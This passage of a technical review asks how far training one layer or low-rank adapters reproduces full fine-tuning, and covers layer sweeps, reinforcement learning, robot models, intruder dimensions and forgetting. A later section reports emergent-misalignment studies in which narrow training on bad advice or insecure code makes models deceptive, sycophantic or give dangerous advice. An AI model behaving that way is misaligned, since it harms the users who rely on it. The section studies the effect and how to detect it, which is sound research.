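Measuring log-odds instead of accuracy could separate these explanations. If the changes in log-odds from the 32 single-layer models add up to the full model's change, the contributions are spread across the layers; otherwise, the layers depend on each other. Repeating the test after training with gradients would also be useful, because forward-only training spreads random changes over every layer whether they help or not.

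This result means that a high recovered share shows only that one layer has enough capacity for the task, not where full fine-tuning makes its changes.

### Blocks of layers and the problem of late adapters

Studies of LoRA broadly agree that training the top layers works poorly, though most train several layers at a time. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, divided OLMo2 models into five equal blocks of layers and put adapters in only some of them. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with adapters only in the second block from the bottom, compared with 28% with adapters in every layer.

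The larger models had smaller gaps. For the 13-billion-weight model, training the middle three blocks gave the best score, 30% against 27% for training all layers. For the 32-billion-weight model, training the second and third blocks was best, with 32% against 29%. The best combination differed from model to model and was picked by comparing several on the same test, so the 3-point leads may partly reflect that selection. The 9.5-point lead is too large for selection alone to explain.

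These results don't measure the recovered share as defined here, because a block in the 7-billion-weight model has six or seven layers rather than one, and the comparison is with all-layer LoRA, which may itself fall short of full fine-tuning. All-layer LoRA would also be easy to beat if its settings were poorly chosen. The results do support the idea that training fewer layers can improve generalisation, as in the example where training w₂ alone produced the right rule.

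Zhao and colleagues also measured how much the attention weights in each layer changed during fine-tuning. In the 13-billion-weight model, they changed about twice as much in the final layer as in the early ones. But in a finer test on ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language, adapters in the last tenth of the same model scored lowest (38.2%) and those in the fifth tenth scored highest (47.7%). So the layer that changes most in full fine-tuning can be a bad choice for training alone. A layer with large gradients on the training examples learns them quickly, but its performance on new inputs depends on the kernel between those inputs and the training examples.

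The best layers may also vary with the task. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) trained adapters in all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B on four datasets and ranked the layers by how much switching off their attention or MLP changed the prediction. The top seven layers for any two datasets overlapped by 39.5% on average, measured as shared layers divided by all layers in either list. That corresponds to about four shared layers, compared with about two for random lists. Only layers 0, 1 and 2 were in the top seven for all four datasets.

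In a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Zuo and colleagues chose 8 of 28 layers by a similar test on the untrained network. Adapters in those layers averaged 59.1% on eight commonsense tasks, compared with 56.9% for standard LoRA of the same rank in all layers. They also found that the value adapters accounted for about 46% of the effect of their attention adapters, and the query and key adapters for 27% each. This mildly supports training W_V if only one of those three can be trained, but the adapters did not cover the output matrix or the MLP.

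Research on "surgical fine-tuning" of image classifiers had already found a similar dependence on the task in 2022. Training a few layers could match or beat training all of them, and the best layers to train depended on how the new images differed from the original training images. For corrupted images, the first few layers worked best.

The clearest account of why a late layer fails comes from a task with a known solution. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, gave models short programs such as "K = apple, B = K, D = B" and asked for the value of D. Each program mixed two such chains, so a model that knew only the format could name one of the two starting words and be right half the time. They trained a tiny adapter at the input of one layer of Qwen3-8B and tested it on chains of 24 lines:

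| Adapter | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 17.5% |
| Layer 14 | 96.5% |
| Layer 26 | 54.5% |

The late adapter learned only to answer with one of the two starting words, and it chose between them at close to chance. It gained 37 points against the early adapter's 79, but it recovered almost nothing when measured by which chain the model picked. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they put ordinary LoRA into all seven matrices of the layer, which gave 90.0% in layer 14 and 52.5% in layer 26.

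Tracing the early adapter's effect through the frozen layers above it showed that, in layers 16 to 22, each line of the program received information from earlier and earlier lines of its own chain, until the model had linked the line to the chain's starting word. Blocking attention from each line to the line that defined its variable in layers 14 to 22 reduced accuracy on chains of six, eight and twelve lines to chance. Blocking the same connections in layers 23 to 29 made almost no difference. The adapter itself can't pass information between tokens, so it only changes the vectors in a way that lets the frozen middle layers do more.

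This explains why performance drops sharply when the adapter is placed too late. An adapter at layer 20 could follow chains of about 20 lines, but one at layer 21 could follow only 5. Looped models, which run the same layers several times, offer a way to test the explanation. In Ouro-1.4B, an adapter at layer 20 worked if another loop followed, because the next loop took its changes through the middle layers again. When the adapter acted only in the last loop, it added almost nothing. The adapter has to come before the layers that do the relevant work, so a rule such as "train the middle layer" can fail in a model where that work happens earlier.

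The pattern partly carries over to ordinary questions. On MuSiQue, where answering a question means combining facts from several paragraphs, Jin and colleagues compared LoRA in early, late and all layers:

| Model | All layers | Early layers | Late layers | Early share | Late share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +12.8 | +11.0 | +0.4 | 86% | 3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | +10.8 | +10.6 | +0.9 | 98% | 8% |
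| Llama-3.1-8B | +20.9 | +20.1 | +10.7 | 96% | 51% |

The gains are in percentage points of exact matches, and the shares are relative to all-layer LoRA. Llama's late layers recover half of the gain, much like the late layers of LLaMA2-7B on DROP. In both cases, it is unclear whether this half comes from better reading or from learning the answer format. An experimenter could find out by adding a control that learns only the format, such as one trained on answers drawn at random from the same paragraph.

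### Rewards instead of correct answers

The strongest claims for training a single layer come from reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues trained one layer at a time in seven Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, using three reinforcement learning algorithms and tasks in mathematics, coding and multi-step decision-making. Training a single layer could recover most of the gain from full training, and sometimes it did better than full training. The best layers were in the middle of the network, and layers near either end contributed much less.

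That ranking was largely consistent across datasets, tasks, model families and algorithms. It fits poorly with the task-dependent layers in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, and with the LLaMA2-7B sweep, where layers near the bottom recovered more on DROP than those in the middle. The studies differ in too many ways to say why. Zuo and colleagues measured the effect of switching layers off, not what each layer could learn when trained alone. The sweep used supervised answers and an older model.

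Reinforcement learning may suit a single layer because it requires less change to the model than training on written solutions. A written solution sets a target for every token, including wording the model would never have produced itself. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit per attempt, and it strengthens what the model can already do at least some of the time. If the model already has the necessary skill, a small adjustment in the right place may be enough to make it use that skill reliably.

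*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives some support for this. The paper tracked Qwen2.5-1.5B while it was trained on a multi-turn game with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model's internal vectors changed most around layer 12, while those in early and late layers stayed comparatively stable. Training also seemed to sharpen features the model already had. But the vectors at layer 12 also depend on the weights of every layer below it, so a large change there doesn't show that training layer 12 alone would have the same effect.

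The robot experiments by Jia and colleagues provide the most complete comparison. Their main model has 18 layers that process images and instructions, and 18 more that generate movements. The model started with success rates of 40–60% on five simulated tasks. Training only layer 14 of the movement layers, about 1% of the weights, performed comparably to full fine-tuning on all five tasks and better on three.

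In this case, it mattered little which movement layer was trained. On one task, training a single movement layer gave final scores between 88% and 95%, while training a single layer in the other half of the model gave scores from 49% to 93%. Layers 13 to 16 all did well. In two other robot models, GR00T-N1.6 and MolmoAct2, training a single layer from the upper part of the movement stack also did about as well as full training.

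In a further experiment on two tasks, training only the attention, only the feed-forward network, or even only the normalisation weights of layer 14 came within 4 points of training the whole layer. Among the attention matrices, only the output matrix did well on both tasks, while results for the value, query and key matrices depended more on the task. This is a reason to include the output matrix in any future version of the LLaMA-7B experiment.

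On a real robot arm, both the one-layer and the fully trained model succeeded in 30 out of 30 trials on each of three tasks: putting away scissors, inserting a screw and cutting open a box. The starting model succeeded in 53% of trials, so training one layer recovered 100% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. But the test was too easy to show small differences between the two trained models. A robot with a true success rate of 90% would have about a 4% chance of succeeding 30 times in a row.

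In both the one-layer and the full runs, Jia and colleagues also trained two small networks, one that adjusted the robot's proposed actions and one that judged them. Two other methods froze the whole robot model and trained only small networks around it. They reached 78% and 82%, or 52% and 62% of the gain from full fine-tuning. These methods differ in other ways, so the comparison is not an exact control, but it suggests that training layer 14 doesn't account for all of the 100% recovered in the one-layer run.

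Jia and colleagues ran the one-layer model in simulation without the additional networks. Its success rate rose during training on all five tasks, and on one of them it ended about level with the complete system, so the layer itself did learn. Measuring the share of full fine-tuning's gain that the layer recovers on its own would require running both the one-layer model and the fully trained model without those networks.

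### When one layer is a reasonable substitute

For supervised training with gradients, the evidence favours training a whole layer between about a sixth and a third of the way up the network. In LLaMA2-7B, layers 5 to 10 each recovered at least 86% of the gain from full fine-tuning on both DROP and WSC. The results for early adapters on MuSiQue and the best block in the smaller OLMo2 model are consistent with this, though they involve more than one layer. For reinforcement learning in language models, a middle layer is the better first guess, and for robot models it is a layer in the upper part of the movement layers.

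Training a single layer without gradients is a poor substitute for full fine-tuning at most layers. The first layer with extreme activations works better, but only as a substitute for full fine-tuning that also doesn't use gradients.

Training one layer is most likely to reproduce the gain from full fine-tuning when the pretrained model can already do most of the task and needs a similar adjustment across inputs. This was the case for the simple word and number tasks on which a rank-1 update matched full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-0.5B. It is less likely to succeed when later layers have to combine new information and the trained layer comes too late to supply it. The share of the gain that one layer reproduces is also meaningful only if full fine-tuning improved the score enough, which rules out COPA and most of the Qwen3-8B sweep. Even a share of 100% justifies predicting only the score of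 full fine-tuning, because models with equal scores can differ in other ways.

Finding the layer can take more computation than it saves. By the earlier rule of thumb, a one-layer run takes about half as much computation as a full run on average, so trying all 32 layers takes about as much as 16 full runs. That search makes sense for a researcher who wants to know where a model can learn, but it saves computation only if the same layer works for many later tasks. The stable rankings that Zhang and colleagues found would allow such reuse in reinforcement learning, but supervised training has no comparable result across so many models and tasks.

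The layers in the LLaMA-7B study meet few of these conditions. Its middle range recovers about two thirds of full fine-tuning's gain when whole layers train on up to 1,000 examples, and its deep range recovers less on DROP. Nobody has measured how much W_V alone recovers with eight examples. With so few, full fine-tuning gained little on most of the study's datasets, so W_V would have hardly any gain to recover. A useful test would keep the 1,000 examples and train W_V, the output matrix and the whole layer separately in layers 6 and 18, with learning rates tuned for each. If W_V did nearly as well as the whole layer, the sweep's results would extend to the matrix Shen and colleagues chose.

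## When equal scores hide different models

Two models can differ even when the recovered share is 100%. If each gets 90% of 1,000 questions right, they can disagree on as many as 200, because they may get different questions wrong. They can also differ on inputs outside the test, in how much they have forgotten since pretraining, and in which weights changed.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely for LoRA, which usually puts small adapters in every layer. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared models with nearly equal test scores. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa-base scored 87.5% after full fine-tuning and 87.0% with rank-8 adapters, but the two methods changed the weight matrices in different ways.

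### New directions in the weights

Any weight matrix is a sum of simple parts:

W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part takes the input's component along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ, and adds the result to the output in the direction uᵢ. The vᵢ are perpendicular to each other, and so are the uᵢ. Splitting a matrix this way is called the singular value decomposition, and the uᵢ and vᵢ with the largest σᵢ are the matrix's dominant directions.

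Shuttleworth and colleagues decomposed each matrix before and after fine-tuning. They took the ten strongest output directions y₁ to y₁₀ of the new matrix and compared each one with all the original directions xᵢ. If

maxᵢ |cos(yⱼ, xᵢ)| < ε

for a chosen threshold ε, then yⱼ resembles none of the original directions, and they call it an intruder dimension. This may look impossible, since the original directions together span the whole space. But a vector spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/√4096, or 0.016, with each of them.

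Full fine-tuning almost never produced intruder dimensions. LoRA produced them in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16 and in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to 256. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none and looked much like full fine-tuning.

The likely reason is how concentrated the update is. Suppose the change to a matrix has an overall size of 10 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). A rank-1 change has strength 10 in a single direction, while one spread evenly over 400 directions has a strength of only 10/√400 = 0.5 in each, too weak to displace the dominant directions of the original matrix.

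Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong an update has to be. For a square matrix such as W_V, their threshold is

θ = 1/φ(z),  φ(z) = (1/p) Σᵢ z / (z² − σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over the p singular values σᵢ of the original matrix and z is slightly larger than the largest of them. An intruder should appear when the update's own largest singular value exceeds θ, provided that the update points in a random direction relative to the original ones.

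In 82% of 9,840 scans of adapted matrices, the formula predicted the strength at which an intruder first appeared to within a factor of two. Assigning every matrix the median for its adapter would have done slightly better, at 83%. The adapters at their trained strength provide better evidence for the formula. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, it ranked them correctly 89% of the time on average.

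The theory also fits full fine-tuning, which spread its change to a matrix over roughly 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and roughly 345 in Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest new component typically reached less than 1% of the threshold.

Intruders are common with LoRA but not inevitable. Xie and Alanwar found them even in Mamba, a language model without attention. With rank-256 adapters, however, they found that the share of affected matrices ranged from none in OLMo-2 to 91% in Mistral-7B. *VeFA* (2025) also reports intruders across several language tasks and finds that even a moderate number in a layer can account for much of the update, so counting them is an incomplete measure of how much a model has changed.

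### Forgetting at equal accuracy

Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting in RoBERTa by its loss on a sample of its pretraining text. At equal accuracy on the new task, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning. At high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more. Among the LoRA runs on MNLI, those with more intruder dimensions forgot more (rank correlation 0.97), but the number of intruder dimensions had no significant relation to test accuracy.

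Intruders can't explain all forgetting, because full fine-tuning forgot a lot without having any. The correlation could also be misleading, since a higher learning rate changes everything more. To test for a causal effect, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest intruder in each fine-tuned matrix and multiplied its singular value by a factor λ:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1) σ u vᵀ

For LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics with rank-256 adapters, setting λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking a pretrained direction of similar strength increased forgetting instead.

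This control is a bit too easy to beat, because pretrained directions hold what the model is supposed to remember. A fairer control would weaken or strengthen another part of the update. Xie and Alanwar did something close to this by strengthening an adapter only in the matrices above their predicted thresholds, or only in those below, while keeping the overall size of the added change equal. They then measured perplexity (e raised to the average next-token loss) on ordinary text. In Mistral-7B, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they strengthened the matrices above the thresholds, and to 39 when they strengthened those below. In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose by 4.2 and 2.7, respectively. These results support the causal claim, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

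The difference matters more when training continues. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging the LoRA adapter into the weights after each task. LoRA and full fine-tuning had equal test scores after the first task, but LoRA's performance on earlier tasks then fell faster, especially at low ranks.

The two methods may also learn different features from the same data. According to *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning*, full fine-tuning favors simple features, while LoRA favors features that were common in the pretraining data. The models would score the same where both kinds of feature predict the label, but make different predictions on inputs where only one kind does.

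### How widely full training changes the weights

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, compared trained versions of Qwen3-14B with the base model. About 98% of the weights had changed, whether the training was supervised learning on worked solutions or reinforcement learning. The share was 97% in the embeddings, 98% in the transformer layers and the output matrix, and 55% in the normalisation weights. By contrast, training only W_V in one layer of LLaMA-7B leaves 99.75% of the weights unchanged.

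Some of the paper's figures look odd. It reports 1.44 billion changed weights, but 98% of a 14-billion-weight model would be about ten times that. The supervised and reinforcement learning runs each took about 140 steps, and their learning rates differed by a factor of 50, yet the total size of the change differed by only about 1%. Part of the measured change may have existed before these runs, for example if the comparison used the wrong starting checkpoint. A figure near 98% is still plausible for supervised training, because Adam moves even weights with tiny gradients, but the evidence for reinforcement learning is weak.

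Training layer 8 alone matched full fine-tuning on WSC, so the task didn't require changes to every layer. Full fine-tuning changed the other layers anyway, so two models with the same WSC score may have very different weights in those layers. These differences can affect what the models do on other inputs.

### What carries over to a one-layer run

LoRA limits the rank of the change to each matrix and usually adapts every layer. Training a single layer limits where the model changes but not the rank of the change, so findings about intruder dimensions in LoRA may not apply. With very little training data, however, the change to W_V also has low rank.

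The gradient for W_V is a sum of terms that each end in hⱼᵀ, where hⱼ is the vector of a training token as it enters the layer. The layers below are frozen, so these vectors stay the same at every step, and however long plain gradient descent runs, the total change ΔW_V has no effect on inputs orthogonal to all of them. Eight 40-token headlines give 320 vectors, so the rank of ΔW_V is at most 320 out of a possible 4,096. With one headline, it is at most 40. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, because the lower layers change and produce new vectors during training. With 1,000 headlines, the limit disappears for the one-layer run too.

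The trained W_V in the LLaMA-7B study might therefore contain intruder dimensions, particularly after 200 passes over the same few texts. An experimenter could check by comparing the largest singular value of ΔW_V with the threshold θ, then decomposing the trained matrix.

The results on forgetting suggest that one-layer training might also cause it, but they don't establish this. Training one layer can't build up intruder dimensions in 32 layers at once, but every later layer still receives the trained layer's altered output. Much of the model's behaviour could therefore change even though most of its weights are frozen. Measuring the loss on ordinary text alongside the task score would show how much the model has forgotten.

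### One adapter, broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow harmful training, is the clearest case of a small change in one place having wide effects. Turner, Soligo and colleagues put a single rank-1 adapter in layer 24 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and 21.5% of the model's answers were misaligned. Full fine-tuning produced 36%. If both figures came from the same training data and the original model's rate was near zero, the adapter would have recovered about 60% of the effect of full fine-tuning.

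These rates usually come from answers to eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training data. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Besides running the full fine-tunes, Turner, Soligo and colleagues checked whether different fine-tunes share a mechanism. In the follow-up study, they extracted a misalignment direction from the activations of one rank-1 fine-tune. According to Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, they steered the original model by adding this direction, and removed it from that fine-tune and two others. This is much better evidence of a shared mechanism than a matching score, because it tests whether different fine-tunes depend on the same direction. However,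 all the models in these transfers came from one instruction-tuned checkpoint.

The single adapter's output direction was almost perpendicular to that misalignment direction. So even in this very simple case, the frozen layers produce much of the effect, and a researcher can't tell from the adapter's two vectors alone how they will affect the rest of the network.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-1 set-up in the same model with risky financial advice as training data. They reproduced the misalignment but not a second finding, that the adapter's vector turns sharply at the moment misalignment sets in. To detect a turn, they compared the adapter's vector v at training step t with its values five steps earlier and later:

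cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

A straight path gives −1 and a complete reversal gives +1. They saw a spike around step 200 in the first phase of training, but it did not line up with the misalignment rate, and later phases had many peaks. One weakness in their evidence on timing is that they compare the single adapter's spike with misalignment rates from a run that had adapters throughout the model.

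Rao and colleagues also found that a difference in answer length had made an early result misleading. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model permanently, and further examples of bad advice then had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the lengths were similar, further bad advice made the model misaligned again.

Whether a low-rank adapter is a good substitute for full fine-tuning depends on the harmful data. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct both ways, with the adapters in all layers, and found these rates of misaligned answers:

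| Training data | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |

LoRA gives a good estimate of full fine-tuning on medical advice, but on insecure code it produces misalignment that full fine-tuning hardly produces at all. In one series of runs on code, the misalignment rate rose as the rank fell, from 1.3% at rank 64 to 5.1% at rank 32, 7.4% at rank 8 and 10.4% at rank 1. Smaller Qwen models stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

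Full fine-tuning on code ended with a higher training loss than LoRA, but misalignment stayed close to zero even at a learning rate where the losses matched, so learning less probably doesn't explain the difference. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens an existing "misaligned persona" that also makes such code more likely. In their account, full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill without the persona. If that is right, someone who studied only the rank-1 model would describe a mechanism that the fully fine-tuned model doesn't use.

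Their measurements of the activations only partly fit this. On the answers they had used to estimate the misalignment direction, rank-1 training moved the model towards it (a cosine of 0.17) and full fine-tuning moved the model away (−0.10). On independent text, all the instruction-tuned models moved away from it, and full fine-tuning moved the model furthest.

The direction's role also depends on when one intervenes. In a model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing the direction after training cut misalignment from about 21% to 10%. Pushing the model away from the direction during training raised misalignment from about 19% to 28%. The model apparently learned the same behaviour in another way.

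Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different profiles across these behaviours. Comparing a one-adapter model with a full fine-tune on each behaviour would therefore be a stricter test of whether they are equivalent than comparing their overall rates.

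The one-adapter models are still the best argument for using one-layer training as a research tool. But a researcher has to test the mechanism in a model fully fine-tuned on the same data before claiming that full fine-tuning works the same way.

### Where a change acts and where training works

A successful adapter in layer 24 does not by itself show that misalignment arises there. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) started with models that had adapters throughout and searched for the parts responsible for misalignment. They fine-tuned the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. In each model, they picked the five attention heads that contributed most to a misalignment direction at layer 23 and replaced their outputs with those of the same heads in the original model, run on the same text.

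| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing five selected heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Three of the five heads were the same in all three models. The test used only nine prompts, but the drop was large for two of the models, so these heads help produce the behaviour.

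This doesn't mean that training stored the misalignment in those heads. A head's output depends on its input as well as its weights, so the replacement also removes the effects of any changes in earlier layers that the head passes on. The search also covered only attention heads below layer 23, not MLPs or later layers. Haseeb and Tahir say that layer 23 is where they could trace the direction, not necessarily where the misalignment first arises.

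*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found a sharper version of this gap when editing facts in GPT-J. The paper used causal tracing, which adds noise to the words that name a fact's subject, then restores the clean activations at one layer and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. The tracing results gave essentially no guidance on which MLP layer to edit, even though layers with a large effect seem to be where the model stores the fact. In a variant of the task where tracing results were related to editing success, the choice of layer still predicted success far better than the tracing results did.

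A toy network makes this less surprising. Its first layer adds 3 to a running sum that starts at zero, and its second layer adds nothing, so the output is 3. Removing the first layer's contribution removes the whole output, so a tracing method would attribute the answer to that layer. But we can change the output to 5 by making either the first layer add 5 or the second layer add 2. The second layer is therefore a good place to edit, even though it played no part in the original answer. The same can happen in a transformer, because each layer can add to or cancel what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream.

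Likewise, training one layer successfully doesn't show where full fine-tuning makes its changes or where in-context learning happens. If a trained W_V in layer 18 had matched the prompted LLaMA-7B on every headline, the match would have shown that layer 18 can produce the right outputs, but the prompted model might have computed them in layers 10 to 15. A layer that trains badly can still be essential if its pretrained weights already suit the task.

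Localisation does sometimes point to a good layer. *LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt et al., 2026) studied models that answer in the wrong language. Given English instructions and a question in another language, Qwen-3-32B got 60.5% of answers right on the knowledge test MMLU but gave only 8% in the question's language. Tamo and colleagues converted each layer's activations into words and found that the target language emerged mainly in the final layers. They then trained only those layers, 3–5% of the weights, and more than 98% of answers were in the right language, about the same as with full fine-tuning.

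Choosing a language is an unusually favourable case because the model can do it in late layers, after determining the content of its answer. In the chains of variable assignments that Jin and colleagues studied, a late adapter could fix the form of the answer but not the reasoning. To show that the localisation itself explains the result, one must also train an equal number of earlier layers and find that they do worse. If they did just as well, the final layers would be only one of several good places to train, as in the toy network.
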